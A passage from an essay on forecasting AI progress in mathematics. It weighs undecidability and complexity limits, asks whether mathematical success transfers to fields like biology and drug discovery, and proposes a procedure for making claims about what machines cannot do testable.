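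A practical obstacle, such as an inability to plan over long periods, should move the forecast to a later date, since engineers will probably overcome it with time. A claim that no algorithm can do the task should move some probability to "never", because waiting won't help if the claim is true. Metaculus's estimate of 2035 was a forecast of delay, so its failure shows that people overestimated the practical obstacles, but it is very little evidence about whether Gödel's theorem limits machines.

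### Limits on machines and people

Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo did base a prediction on results from logic. Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, give an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Finding a proof means finding out whether a statement follows from a given set of axioms.
2. For most useful sets of axioms, no algorithm can answer this for every statement, or every algorithm that can is extremely slow.
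3. A problem that is this difficult in general will remain difficult on any computer we can build.
4. AI will therefore not change the fact that settling important open questions is inherently difficult.

The second step is established mathematics. It applies even to some theories that an algorithm can decide, such as Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that deciding the hardest statements of length n in this theory takes at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a positive constant. Adding a certain fixed number of symbols to the statement squares this bound. Some fairly short statements therefore have no proof or disproof that anyone could write out in practice.

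The argument is weakest where it moves from all statements to the ones mathematicians care about. A general method must handle the worst cases, but proving the Riemann hypothesis takes only one proof. Dean and Naibo recognised this gap and tried to fill it with evidence. They observed in 2025 that automated methods had mostly succeeded by brute-force search for a particular object. Brute force alone cannot confirm that a program never halts, and they knew of no important statement of this kind that automated methods had settled.

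The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts, and its proof does not work by checking cases. Dean and Naibo had allowed for something like this by offering their argument as reassurance only until a headline announced an automated proof of an important open question. That condition made their prediction more useful than a general remark about the limits of computation, because readers could tell when the prediction no longer held.

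Undecidability and proven lower bounds still limit every machine. A forecast that no program will ever solve the whole halting problem can safely be given a probability of practically 100%. But these results give no reason to expect people to outperform machines. If the shortest proof of a statement is too long for any computer to store, a mathematician can't write it out either. Undecidability would imply a human advantage only if people could do what algorithms cannot, and nobody has shown that they can. People and machines will both still fail at many problems. Tao (2026) notes in *Math 2.0* that there is no limit to how difficult mathematical problems can be, and that most of those at the current frontier remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computing.

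Forecasters should also check whether the limit they are relying on has been proved. Computer scientists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years before AI systems refuted it. The belief that P and NP are different, which underlies much of what people say about hard problems, is also unproved. A forecast that depends on such an assumption should include some chance that it is false. A forecast that relies only on the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't need this allowance, because Turing's proof doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

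### Does success in mathematics carry over to other fields?

Even if AI faces no limit in mathematics, it could face one elsewhere. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, and in the same talk Tao gives three reasons. People agree on what counts as a correct proof and software can check it, the work needs no physical experiments, and there is a large amount of high-quality written mathematics to learn from. He thinks AI companies prioritize mathematics over other applications for these reasons. He finds current AI much weaker on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data, and he calls its abilities "extremely jagged".

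Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous neuroscientist, makes a similar argument about research in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (2026). With Lean, a model can try huge numbers of approaches and keep only the steps that are certainly correct. Biologists have to rely on data, which never give complete certainty, and progress in biology has rarely had to wait for a mathematical proof. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly, because so much of it depends on getting the mathematics right, but does not expect better mathematics by itself to drive progress in biology.

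Williams considers the possibility of AI models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. It would be odd to cite this as support for Penrose, who treated mathematics as the clearest case of non-computable insight, because a lack of mathematical insight would not be a natural explanation for that pattern.

There is also a good case that the skills will spread beyond mathematics. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the company's 2025 olympiad model had reached gold "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". The model that refuted the unit distance conjecture was also general-purpose. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI.

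Häggström, a mathematician, agrees that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and he notes that AI has advanced just as dramatically in software engineering and cybersecurity. Some people have replied that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than anyone thought. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, accepts this but answers that finding much more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier than expected. His reply is a good reason not to feel safe just because a task looks hard. It isn't evidence that finding such algorithms is easy, since one problem can be easier than it looks for reasons that don't apply to another.

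The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Tao's list and Yudkowsky's phrase both make testing important. They differ mostly on how many valuable tasks have a good enough test. AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how well its results can be tested. A program can measure whether a new training method improves a model's score, but the experiment may be expensive, and a higher score may not mean a better model.

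Even capable AI can also be slow to have a wide effect. In 2025 LEAP's experts expected drugs discovered by AI to account for 5% of sales of recently approved American drugs by 2030 and 25% by 2040. Those with low forecasts pointed out that approval usually takes more than ten years. The same panel was too cautious about mathematics, so it may be too cautious about drugs as well, but a better model cannot make patients respond to a drug sooner.

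Mayland reasoned the same way about self-driving taxis. The median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland expected 2.2%, because companies would have to build the cars and deal with regulators one city at a time. He compared AI capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. For work that depends on trials, factories or permits, a forecaster should therefore estimate separately when a machine will be able to do the task and when the effects will appear.

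### A procedure for impossibility claims

A claim that machines cannot do something, such as the claim that AI lacks mathematical judgement, is useful to forecasters once it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

1. **State the task that would fail.** "AI has no judgement" is too vague. A better version gives an AI system and a group of specialists the same 100 recent conjectures, and asks both to pick the ten that other mathematicians will work on most over the next two years. The claim is that the system will do worse.
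2. **Ask whether people can do it.** If the specialists do no better than chance, a failure by the machine is not evidence of a special human ability. Many claims based on undecidability fail at this point, because people can't solve the halting problem either.
3. **Set a date.** Suppose the specialists and the system make their choices by the end of 2027, and someone counts the papers at the end of 2029. Without a date, every failure seems to support the claim and every success only moves the wall further away.
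4. **Say in advance what would count as refutation.** Here, the system refutes the claim if its ten conjectures attract at least as many papers as the specialists' ten. The rules should also say who does the counting and how much human help the system may have. People still disagree about how much of the Riemann proof to credit to Levent Alpöge, and the two-year wait for a Millennium Prize shows how far an official result can lag behind events.

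It also helps to write down in advance how much each outcome would change your mind. Before the olympiad results, Christiano said that a gold medal by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said a silver or bronze would change neither.

Suppose that in the conjecture test, the system has a 10% chance of matching the specialists if the practical reading is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Success would lower the probability of the practical reading from the first example's 1.6% to about 0.3%. Failure would raise it to only about 3.6%, because a system could fail for many ordinary reasons, such as poor training data. If the two chances were equal, neither result would change the probability.
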